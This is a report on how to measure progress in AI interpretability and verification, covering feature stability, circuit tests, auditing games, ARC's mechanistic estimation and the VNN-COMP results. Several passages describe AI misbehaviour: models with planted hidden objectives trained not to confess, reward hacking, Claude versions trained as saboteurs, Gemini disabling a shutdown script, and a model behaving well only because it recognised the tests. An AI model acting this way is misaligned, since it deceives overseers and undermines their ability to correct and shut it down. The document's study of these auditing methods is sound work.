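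The numerator is uncertain too. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million features in an Anthropic autoencoder, presumably the one Amodei had in mind, ever became active in 10 million tokens of text.

The features that do become active may partly be accidents of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether training again from a different random start would produce the same features. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input instead of describing the activations at one point. For one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, about 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 had a close match in another run. In a dictionary of a million, about 2 percent did. Enlarging the dictionary thirtyfold therefore yielded only about twice as many stable features.

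Most of the features that recurred across runs closely tracked a single neuron, so they revealed little new. In the largest dictionary, roughly nine in ten of the features that closely tracked a single neuron recurred in another run, compared with about one in a hundred of the others. The features that did not recur may still be useful, since they include many specific concepts that single neurons do not capture. But a funder who paid per feature would mostly be paying for features that another laboratory could not reproduce.

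A stricter target would count only features with a valid label. In a common test, one AI model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it. It then uses the label alone to sort new passages by whether the feature is active or inactive. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran this test in *Sparse Transformer* on the neurons of small language models they had trained on children's stories. Sorting by label was correct for 60.5 percent of passages with an ordinary model and 86.6 percent with a model they had designed to be easy to interpret. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time, so the labels closed about a fifth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score for the ordinary model, and about three-quarters for the interpretable one.

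These are average accuracies, and turning them into a share of features with valid labels would require choosing a pass mark. Broad labels can also score too well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

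Progress in circuit tracing could be measured as the share of prompts explained. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They reported this figure honestly, and it is probably the most quoted success rate in the field, but it would make a poor target because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. A team could raise the figure to half by choosing easier prompts. The researchers also stress that even a successful trace captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Their method does not explain the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and it fills the gap between the real activations and the reconstructed ones with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

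One proposal addresses both the choice of easy cases and the lack of a unit for measuring how much has been explained. It would require an explanation to account for 90 percent of the bits of optimisation in a randomly chosen part of the model. The bits measure how unlikely it is that the part would work as well as it does by chance. If only one in 2^100 random settings of its weights would perform as well, training has put 100 bits of optimisation into it. An explanation accounts for 90 of those bits if one in 2^10 (about one in a thousand) of the settings that fit the explanation would perform as well. Choosing the part at random stops researchers from reporting only what they already understand. But there is no practical way to count these bits for a large language model. The closest attempts so far, known as surprise accounting, use tiny networks such as those in the AlgZoo collection.

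### Checking explanations against a known answer

In a commercial model, nobody knows the true features, so a researcher cannot tell a real one from an artefact of the method. Korznikov and colleagues built their interpretable model partly to avoid this problem. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at once, so each neuron has to specialise. The team treated these neurons as the true features. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and measured how closely the features each found matched the neurons, on a scale from 0 (unrelated directions) to 1 (identical directions). The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465.

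The team set both tools to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, which would not be possible in practice. The model is also tiny and was trained only on children's stories. If the standard tool recovers the true features this imprecisely under such favourable conditions, there is little reason to trust its feature counts for a model many thousands of times larger. The result does give the field a score it lacked, one that a method cannot raise simply by reconstructing more.

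Circuits have a similar problem. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing it, to see whether the behaviour disappears, or by removing everything else, to see whether the behaviour survives. A circuit could pass both tests and still reveal little about the task if the model needed the same parts for everything it does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined this for six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five open models. For each task, they extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 examples, then measured how much the circuits agreed within a task (consistency) and whether removing a circuit harmed performance on its own task more than on the others (specificity).

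The answers depended on the size of the components. When Li and Subramani divided each model into a few hundred large components, the circuits were consistent. With one of their two extraction methods, 88.6 percent of the components in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. But the circuits were not specific. Removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did (5.4 points with the second method). When they divided the models into hundreds of thousands of neurons, the circuits became specific, but consistency fell to about 4 percent.

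The choice of method mattered even more than the choice of task. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The models had two to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the study has only preliminary results for circuits built from features, as in the Dallas example. Still, a funder who set "circuits for 90 percent of tasks" as a milestone could receive many descriptions of the same general-purpose components.

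### Finding planted faults

Researchers can test whether their explanation of a model helps them find something wrong with it, instead of measuring how much of the model they have explained. One such test is the auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group, which does not know what the fault is, has to find it.

The first prominent example was the 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which researchers taught a model about errors in the scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that the training had not rewarded, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores. Four teams investigated it blind, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders and, according to Anthropic, a search of the training data.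 Three of the four found the hidden objective. The study tested only this one model, so it could not show how often the same teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replica for others to practise on, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, produced a much larger set of 56 models. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of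 the ten was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second AI write the openings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued without its usual chat format. This tool did not look inside the model. Five tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models to audit, but on harder ones they made little difference or lowered it. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The results varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but the tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned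 from examples and had the stronger training.

That variation is a problem for the whole approach, because a laboratory could raise its hit rate by planting faults in the way that makes them easier to find. Natural faults may also differ from planted ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected thousands of such cases and asked another AI to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with or without one of three tools for reading activations. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted faults, but here none of them improved on reading the transcript alone, whichever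 of three leading AI models made the predictions.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit mattered. This is a strong negative result for tools that read activations. It does not cover tools that alter them, which the researchers excluded because altering the model comes close to running the experiment. Predicting the effect of an edit is also a different task from finding a hidden aim. Each case cost roughly a dollar or two to produce, so a funder could afford to repeat the test on every new model.

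### False alarms

AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate for its investigator because all 56 of its models have a planted fault. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a different automated auditor, which read 50 answers at a time, on Llama models without planted faults. When the answers came from direct questions, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk in only 8 percent of attempts on the original Llama model and 18 percent on a version trained to imitate a harmless model. With two other prompts, it cleared the original in 49 and 53 percent of attempts. Its false-alarm rate therefore ranged from 47 to 92 percent. Most of the accusations were vague, typically that the model secretly wanted to maximise user engagement, and a human reader might have dismissed them.

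Suppose that one model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and that an auditor finds 58 percent of the faults but also accuses half of the healthy models. Among 1,000 models, it would raise 29 correct alarms and 475 false ones. A model that triggered the alarm would have about a 6 percent chance of being faulty, barely above the 5 percent it had before anyone looked. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 3 percent. (The 58 percent and the false alarms come from different auditors, so this is an illustration and not a measurement of either.)

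The best published result from a test that included benign models comes from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work and included two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97 percent confident about each saboteur, but he cleared the benign models with much less confidence, saying only that each had less than a 50 percent chance of being a saboteur. The agent alone caught only one saboteur, because its summaries averaged across conversations and hid the incriminating ones.

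This audit tested behaviour, not interpretability. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their actions or to recognise tests, either of which could have made them harder to catch. Two healthy models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly accused 78 percent of healthy models would still clear both about one time in 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, an auditor would have to clear 59 healthy models in a row.

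### The goal for 2027

Amodei announced in 2025 that Anthropic was aiming to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is the best-known dated target in interpretability. He separately bet that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, as an MRI scan does for patients. This more cautious bet suggests that he saw the 2027 goal as a stretch.

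On the public evidence, interpretability was well short of the goal in late 2026. The best score on AuditBench was 58 percent with ten guesses, from a tool that does not use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, which Amodei had presented as a breakthrough, added almost nothing. Anthropic may have better unpublished methods. The AuditBench investigator was one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools, since in the study they often produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. A year of progress could change this, but it would have to be much faster than the progress since 2025.

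The goal would be hard to judge even with full access, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in a commercial model against which to measure "most model problems". The goal also doesn't specify what hit rate or false-alarm rate would count as "reliably". It is unclear whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year, an ambiguity the asteroid survey shared. A version that outsiders could judge might require an auditor to find 80 percent of the faults that an independent group had planted in 50 models the auditor had never seen, and to raise no false alarms on 59 healthy models.

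### Full understanding or practical tasks

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for this kind of practical success. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but has turned to problems where it can measure whether a method works. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how well they reconstructed activations. In hindsight the team thinks this taught it little, because nobody could say how a given error affected the tool's usefulness. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team then gave autoencoders lower priority.

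The team now recommends choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Studying a model's internals has also had practical successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic researchers suppressed that recognition, bad behaviour reappeared in about 8 percent of cases.

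Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older ambition. He argues that it may never be possible to tell an honest model from a scheming one by its outward behaviour, and that understanding the mechanism could settle the question, much as a debugger can find a fault that a programmer has spent hours guessing at. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, so that knowing why a method works will be more useful than knowing that it worked once. He points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team trained those models from scratch to be simple, however, and has not yet shown that the method works on an existing large model.

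The strongest objection to Gao's approach is that a model contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind. To be certain of even one answer about the model, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it. The worry about Nanda's approach is that researchers who judge their progress every few weeks will abandon ideas that need ten years. Both sides accept that a proxy can mislead. Nanda's team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly announce their lies.

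A funder who sided with Gao would fund work to completely explain a series of progressively larger models, perhaps starting with one the size of GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI released in 2018. Gao says that the strictest measures his field can devise give every existing method a score of zero. The funder's board would therefore have to accept no visible progress for years, or use weaker measures and replace them as researchers learn to beat them. A funder who sided with Nanda would set targets for the share of planted faults that researchers detect, and would commission new faults every year because researchers will learn to pass tests that use the old ones. For a long programme, the detection rate seems the better main target, because it can fall as well as rise and a fall is worth knowing about. A smaller sum could still usefully go towards full understanding, through longer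 grants with no percentage target.

A target based on the percentage of a large model explained fails the first of the five tests because estimates of the whole differ a thousandfold. It also fails the fourth, because researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each new model. If every year's models made the existing coverage obsolete, holding 90 percent would mean explaining half of a new model in about four weeks. A target based on detecting planted faults has a clear denominator, and outsiders can check it because the AuditBench models are public. A new round of tests is cheap, but nobody can yet estimate the cost of raising the hit rate by ten points. This target should survive changes in technology as long as somebody keeps planting faults in the latest kind of model. Its weakest point is whether it reduces harm, because the planted faults may not resemble natural ones and a developer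 still has to act on what an auditor finds.

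## Complete explanations of very small networks

Another approach is to explain a tiny network completely before trying a larger one. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works mainly on theory, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks for this purpose. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Large language models can do such tasks easily, so a method that cannot explain these networks is unlikely to explain a large model completely. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one network with 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into another with 432 but failed to fully understand it.

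### What counts as an explanation

ARC judges an explanation of a network by the mechanistic estimate it yields, which is a prediction of the network's performance deduced from its weights, without running it on samples. For example, a researcher who knows only that a network has to choose one of ten positions can make a very crude mechanistic estimate that it will be right 10 percent of the time.

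It is hard to draw a clear line between deduction and sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one of ARC's researchers writes for himself, gives an example from number theory. Suppose a mathematician scores every number up to 2^30 (about a billion) as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and wants the average score. She tests 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1, a sum of +60. Sampling assumes that the untested numbers resemble the tested ones, which gives an average of 60/1,000 = 0.06. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the untested numbers balance out, which gives 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006. Both estimates use the same 1,000 results and differ only in what they assume about the rest. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

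ARC scores these estimates by their squared error for a given amount of computation, with random sampling as the baseline. If a network is right with probability p, running it on N random inputs gives an estimate with an average squared error of

p(1 − p)/N.

For a network that is right 95.3 percent of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 runs gives an average squared error of about 0.0000045, or a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method that uses the same amount of computation has to do at least as well on average over many similar networks, since a lucky guess could be close for any one of them.

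ARC's stricter score is surprise accounting, which it measures in bits. One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The explanation uses bits whenever it relies on a fact about the weights that could have been otherwise. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the network's real accuracy still seems to someone who knows the estimate. ARC calls a network fully understood when the two add up to no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Researchers therefore can't "explain" a network by copying out a long list of facts about it, because the list would use too many bits.

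The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that good mechanistic estimates always exist. For random networks, the conjecture is that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. For trained networks, the method would also need "advice", or hints about the structure that training has created. ARC hopes to gather this advice by watching the training, because the final weights might be too scrambled to reveal it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would show. The evidence for the conjecture is mainly that it seems to hold in a set of cases and that there are no convincing counterexamples.

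Beating sampling matters because samples can miss rare disasters. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No ordinary test before then would show the problem, but its cause would be somewhere in the weights.

### The ten-parameter network

The smallest network that ARC explains in detail reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. It works in three steps:

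h₁ = ReLU(A x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(B h₁ + A x₁)

scores = C h₂

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A contains two of the parameters, B contains four, and C contains four. The network's answer is the position with the higher score.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which makes the mechanism easier to see. Its A is (1, −1), the rows of B are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of C are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the inputs are 3 and 5, h₁ is (3, 0). Multiplying by B gives (−3, 3), adding A × 5 gives (2, −2), and ReLU turns this into (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the answer is the first position, which is correct because 3 is smaller than 5. For any two inputs, the gap between the scores is exactly twice the gap between the numbers.

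The trained network is slightly inaccurate. Its second score minus its first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane the input falls in. In four of the regions, knowing whether a₀ or a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. The line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, runs through the other two regions. There the network would be perfect only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

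This small mismatch accounts for all the errors. The network changes its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which is tilted away from the correct line by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. That leaves a thin sliver of wrong answers in each of the two regions, and together the slivers span 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. The test inputs come from a bell-curve distribution that favours no direction, so the error rate is

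1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each number in B is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
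| The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after this, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. But ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so even with ten parameters, the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

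### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC explained the ten-parameter network by checking each region in turn. This becomes impossible in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons that can each be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, although most of them presumably never occur. Checking every region would take far more computation than sampling. It would also fail surprise accounting. If each weight takes up 32 bits, training can have put in at most about 14,000 bits of optimisation across all 432 weights. An explanation that uses one bit for each of a million regions would be about 70 times over that limit.

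The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several. ARC's estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function and found five. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest so far with one particular number left out. These leave-one-out maximums are useful because when the largest number is left out, the second-largest becomes the maximum. With 4, 9 and 7, for example, leaving out 9 gives a maximum of 7. ARC then built a network by hand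 that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 percent of the time.

ARC could not get from there to an explanation of the trained network. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that follow no simple pattern, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design, which needs 22. Its account of the five neurons is also only approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones. As often happens in interpretability, the result is a plausible explanation of part of the network. ARC's definition at least makes clear that this explanation is incomplete, because nobody can use it to calculate the network's 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate that accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Adding noise to the weights is an easy way to produce similar networks for testing a method.

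One person claims to have solved the challenge, in a comment on *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano. The claim is unverified, and the code is private. The comment reports an accuracy of 0.953019, which exactly matches a figure from sampling. Sampling takes tens of billions of runs to be reliable to six decimal places, so the exact match may mean both figures came from the same inputs. The comment also gives no results for noisy copies of the network, which are part of the challenge.

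### Progress on random networks

ARC's published progress since January has come from larger but untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The weights are random numbers, and the task is to estimate the network's average output. Without running the network, the method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It describes each distribution by its averages, the correlations between neurons and, in the more elaborate versions, further terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

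Wu and colleagues proved that their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, for a fixed number of layers, high precision and certain simple kinds of neuron. If n is the width and ε the typical error, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and their method n/ε². In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

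The result for rare events is the most relevant to safety. When an event has a probability below 1 in N, an estimate from N samples is worse than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require.

This is real progress on a problem that most people would have left to sampling, but the networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing that could be explained. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep or very narrow random networks. They call trained networks a key challenge, one that probably requires access to the record of training. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares it to part of the "base case" in a proof by induction. ARC expects the next step, following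 a network as it learns, to be much harder. ARC started with random networks because trained networks still contain all the mess of random ones, so researchers who cannot handle the mess will not be able to tell what training has added.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened the same problem to the public in a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activity of its final neurons. Each program can use only as much arithmetic as it would take to run the network about 65,000 times. The program with the lowest squared error wins. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling.

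In the warm-up round the networks had eight layers, and the leading entries appear to have been variants of ARC's own method with small learned networks added. For Phase 1, which ran from June to the end of July with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers raised the depth to 32 layers because they knew their method worked poorly on deep networks. Contrary to their expectation, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the entrant skye_nygaard (2026) ran each network on a fixed, evenly spread set of inputs instead of random ones, and reported a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling on the public test networks.

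Phase 1 is weak evidence against the matching sampling principle, because six weeks of competition cannot show that no better method exists. It is stronger evidence that nobody yet has a mechanistic method that works well on deep networks. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, at 16 layers, with the stated aim of making methods like ARC's more competitive. Networks of that depth are still difficult, but a mechanistic win in Phase 2 would mean less than one in Phase 1 would have. Entries were due by 17 October 2026, and one contestant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The private re-evaluation of the Phase 1 entries was unfinished when Phase 2 opened.

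The rules also show how much protection against cheating a clear metric needs. ARC warned from the start that entrants could cheat the tool that counts their arithmetic, and Phase 2 bans any computation outside it. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out an entry that used the same amount of arithmetic on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggests its designers may have tuned it to the public set. The organisers had kept 50 networks private to catch this kind of tuning.

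Phase 2 offers $80,000 for the lowest errors and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea, chosen at ARC's discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling. ARC needs both prizes because an entrant can score well without understanding anything, and ARC cannot require a mechanistic method by rule because it has no clear definition of one.

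### Christiano's odds and the critics

Christiano says ARC's programme depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, so that an automatic search could explain a network with about as much computation as it takes to train one. He gives this less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years lowers the risk by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

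Christiano also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He does not promise an answer by a certain date, but few AI safety research programmes offer even this much. His 10 percent estimate depends partly on whether ARC can succeed before AI advances too far, so it should be higher if AI takes decades, unless the method itself does not work.

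Success on small networks would still leave several steps to a safer system. ARC wants to follow a large model through training, collect advice about its structure, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train it to lower that estimate. The ARC researcher quoted earlier says the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, which follow no known formula, or on defining the behaviour it would train for.

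A critic in the comments on Christiano's post thinks this last gap cannot be closed by studying the network alone. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on what the person wanted and on facts that the weights do not contain. The critic concludes that even a complete account of the computation would not show which parts matter for safety. Christiano accepts that ARC's methods would never produce a statement such as "the model is trying to take over". He hopes instead to estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong, and to see it jump when a takeover attempt begins. He concedes that a model might take over in a way that no investigation would notice. His reply is reasonable for disasters that people would recognise afterwards, but it does not help much with the subtler failures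 the critic has in mind.

Some researchers, now including Neel Nanda's team, prefer practical tests on large models. Their objection is simpler: AI companies need help with the systems they have today. Christiano says he understands why others choose more pragmatic work. He presents ARC as a backup for the 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

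### Paying for a ladder of sizes

The test is the main attraction for a funder. The networks are public, anyone can measure the squared error with little compute, and ARC cannot explain away a failure. The test should also remain usable as technology changes, because researchers can compare a prediction with sampling for any kind of network, although each new kind is likely to need a new method.

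A milestone might require a method to match sampling by the end of 2028 on 20 new 432-parameter networks that an outside group trains in secret. The group could ask about events too rare for sampling to detect within the computing limit, so that sampling could not win and the group would not have to define "mechanistic". To establish the true answers, it could use far more computation than the entrants, as Wu and colleagues did with about 17 billion samples per network.

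The ladder is less suitable as a schedule. Going from 32 parameters to a trillion, roughly the scale of the largest current models, takes about 35 doublings, so a programme that doubled the size every year would finish in the 2060s. Such steady progress is unlikely, because ARC failed to explain the next network it seriously attempted, which was 13.5 times larger than the 32-parameter one. Christiano also wants a method that handles larger networks just by using more computation, and is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training does. ARC would then spend years on the lowest rungs before climbing rapidly or not at all, and nobody can say what the next rung will cost.

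This work suits a modest budget renewed in stages better than a large commitment lasting decades. The field is small enough for that. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey, estimates that between one and ten people work on it full time. A funder could pay for several years of work on the 432-parameter network and agree in advance to stop if the method still does worse than sampling. ARC alone should not decide whether to continue, since it currently sets the problems, enters its own methods and decides which ideas count as progress.

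## Machine-checked proofs and formal verification benchmarks

ARC's estimates predict how often a network will fail, whereas a proof can rule out a failure for every input it covers. In a machine-checked proof, each step is explicit enough for a small program, the proof checker, to confirm. The proof shows only that, under certain assumptions, a system meets its formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do. A funder can accept such a proof without trusting the person or AI that produced it, but the proof is only as useful as the specification.

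The assumptions behind a proof are often mundane. A proof about a program usually assumes that the compiler and the processor work correctly. A proof about a neural network often assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers, so in a borderline case the running network could break a rule it was proved to obey.

Proofs about neural networks are much less advanced than proofs about ordinary software. A network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set by training, and researchers can prove only simple facts about fairly small networks. Ordinary software consists of instructions that people can read, and AI models have quickly become good at writing it together with a proof.

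### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a network is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if no input within a distance ε changes its answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which each number differs from x by at most ε.

For a photograph, this means that making each pixel very slightly lighter or darker cannot change the label. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many altered photographs to try. A verifier instead calculates limits on the output for all of them at once.

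The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the range it could fall in. Take a network with two inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the point (1, 0.5), y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose that the network answers "yes" whenever y is above 0.7, and that ε is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The method proceeds as follows:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
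- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
- Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
- y lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Since 0.6 is below 0.7, the method cannot prove that the answer stays "yes", even though it always does. The two x₁ terms cancel, which leaves y = 2x₂, so the true range is 0.8 to 1.2. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because its worst case sets x₁ to 0.9 in one place and 1.1 in another.

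Better verifiers fix this in two ways. Linear bound propagation tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs, so x₁ cancels and the lower limit becomes 0.8. Branch and bound cuts the problem into pieces and checks each one. Dividing the range of x₁ into four raises the lower limit to 0.75 in every piece, which is enough. But a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and dividing each into four would create 4^3072 pieces. Verifiers therefore have to choose their cuts carefully, and they still run out of time on hard problems.

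### The verification competition

Researchers compare their neural network verifiers each year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for correctly answering that the property holds or for finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost.

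Thirteen tools competed on 24 sets of questions in the main track of the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets for the year before. A University of Illinois team won in 2026 with α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. The tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94 percent), including every question in 13 of the 24 sets.

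A question counts as solved even when the answer is that the network fails, so the solved count can make the field look closer to finishing its work than it is. The effect is clear in the winner's results on six of the sets.

| Set of questions | Parameters in the largest network | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
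| Sentences put to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The winner solved every chatbot question, but in 61 percent of them the network lacked the desired property. In the traffic-sign set, it could not prove any network robust. Across the whole track, more than a third of the questions it solved ended in a counterexample. Funding based on the share of questions solved would reward better verifiers, which are useful, but that share could reach 100 percent without any network becoming safer.

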